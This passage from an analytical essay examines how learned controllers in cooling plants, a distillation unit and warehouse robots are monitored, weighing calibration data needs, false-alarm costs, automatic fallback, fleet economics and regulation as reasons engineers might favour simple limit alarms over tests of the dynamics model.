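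Conformal prediction needs at least 999 healthy errors to set a threshold with a 0.1% false-alarm rate. Collecting one error every five minutes, that takes about three and a half days, and by then BCOOLER would have replaced its model three times. Engineers could reserve older data for calibration, but then the model cannot train on those data, and the threshold reflects the state of the plant when they were recorded.

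Even with frequent retraining, a model can be slow to adapt to a sudden change in the plant. If it trains on the last 60 days of data, only about a tenth of that data comes from the changed plant a week after the change. The model could remain inaccurate for weeks while its engineers believe that daily updates keep it current.

Calibration is at least easier to automate than the upkeep of a physical model. Software can recalculate a percentile every night, but an engineer has to work out how a new heat exchanger changes the equations. If a controller rarely changes, like the one at ENEOS, engineers could also calibrate once and keep the threshold for months. Upkeep should therefore take less work for learned models than it did for observers, but nobody appears to have measured this in service.

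### What a false alarm costs

A plant operator can ignore an alarm and continue production. If an alarm automatically hands control to a fallback, each false alarm reduces performance by an amount that depends on how good the fallback is.

False alarms would reduce BCOOLER's energy savings only slightly. If one false alarm a day switched control to the rule-based controller for two extra hours, the saving at the better site would fall from 13% to about 12%. The loss would be larger at ENEOS, where the learned controller uses 40% less steam than manual control. Returning to manual control there raises steam use by two-thirds, and operators have to adjust the valves again. If the fallback is unreliable, a false alarm can also reduce safety.

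Automatic fallback has an advantage over pipeline monitors because it takes control away from the learned controller when an alarm goes off. The controller then cannot keep running while people argue about the cause, as the pipeline at Marshall did, unless they switch off the monitor. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying in advance the response to each alarm, the deadline for that response and who has authority to resolve the alarm. That would help, but it would not make people like a monitor that is often wrong.

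Fixed limits also have drawbacks. Gamble and Gao restricted Google's controller to a narrower operating range for safety and accepted smaller energy savings. If the warehouse robot always allowed 75 centimetres to stop, it could avoid the wall on every floor but would waste space on normal ones. A monitor that detected the slippery patch in time would let the robot use a smaller margin elsewhere. Airbus had a similar reason for wanting to detect smaller oscillations.

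In a building, the benefit may be too small to justify the monitor. Water temperature changes slowly enough for BCOOLER to act every five minutes, so a limit alarm usually leaves time to respond. It would leave much less time with a robot moving at 1 metre a second.

### Fleets and legal duties

Identical machines make calibration faster. If they work in similar conditions, 720 robots collect a month's worth of fault-free data in an hour.

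But if each of those robots raises one false alarm a month, the fleet's supervisor receives one every hour. A manufacturer can spread the cost of developing a monitor over the whole fleet, but the cost of responding to alarms grows with the number of machines. Development costs can't be spread as widely across buildings or chemical plants, because each one needs its own model.

If the law required manufacturers to monitor learned controllers, as it does car engines, they would probably build monitors of some kind. The requirement would favour tests of the dynamics model only if manufacturers had to detect changes that limit alarms miss.

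### The case that the pattern will repeat

Companies with learned controllers already have predictions they could check, but the safeguards they describe are mostly limits and overrides. This evidence is direct, but it covers only five deployments and comes from people with an interest in presenting them well. In the general surveys, practitioners report relying on simple thresholds and struggling with false alarms. Few of those respondents worked on controllers, so the surveys apply to controllers only by analogy.

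Once a learned controller works well, a further monitor is harder to justify. ENEOS reports more than four years without problems related to the model. If that is accurate, a monitor installed at the start would have raised no useful alarms, and any false alarm would have interrupted a controller that was working well. An engineer could reasonably argue that the monitor is insurance against a rare failure, but plant managers heard the same argument for observers. The prediction that they will respond the same way to monitors again rests on analogy.

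Regulation may not lead manufacturers to use predictive models in their monitors, because F3269 requires assurance of the monitor itself, and a fixed boundary is easier to assure than a predictive model. The prediction that manufacturers will therefore choose the simplest monitor is based on what aircraft makers did, which was to keep simple checks wherever these met the requirements.

### The case that it will not

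The opposite case is most convincing for fast machines that work close to people or obstacles. Arithmetic alone shows that no fixed margin suits the warehouse robot on both normal and slippery floors. Google's narrower operating range is evidence that companies do give up performance for safety, although in a much slower system.

Cao and Bansal's tests showed that prediction error can also detect changes that other signals miss. This evidence is experimental, and none of it comes from machines in daily service. The argument that modelling error is now a legitimate reason for an alarm does not depend on experiments or analogy, because it follows from the monitor's purpose.

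The rest of the argument is by analogy. Robot manufacturers could spread the cost of a monitor over many units, as Airbus and the car makers did, and might start with one narrow fault such as wheel slip. However, the ADDSAFE designs had the same advantages and still did not reach flight tests.

All five deployments control cooling, distillation or gas treatment, where conditions usually change over minutes and a conventional control system was already in place. They are good evidence about what similar plants will do next, but much weaker evidence about robots and aircraft, where the case for testing the dynamics model is better.
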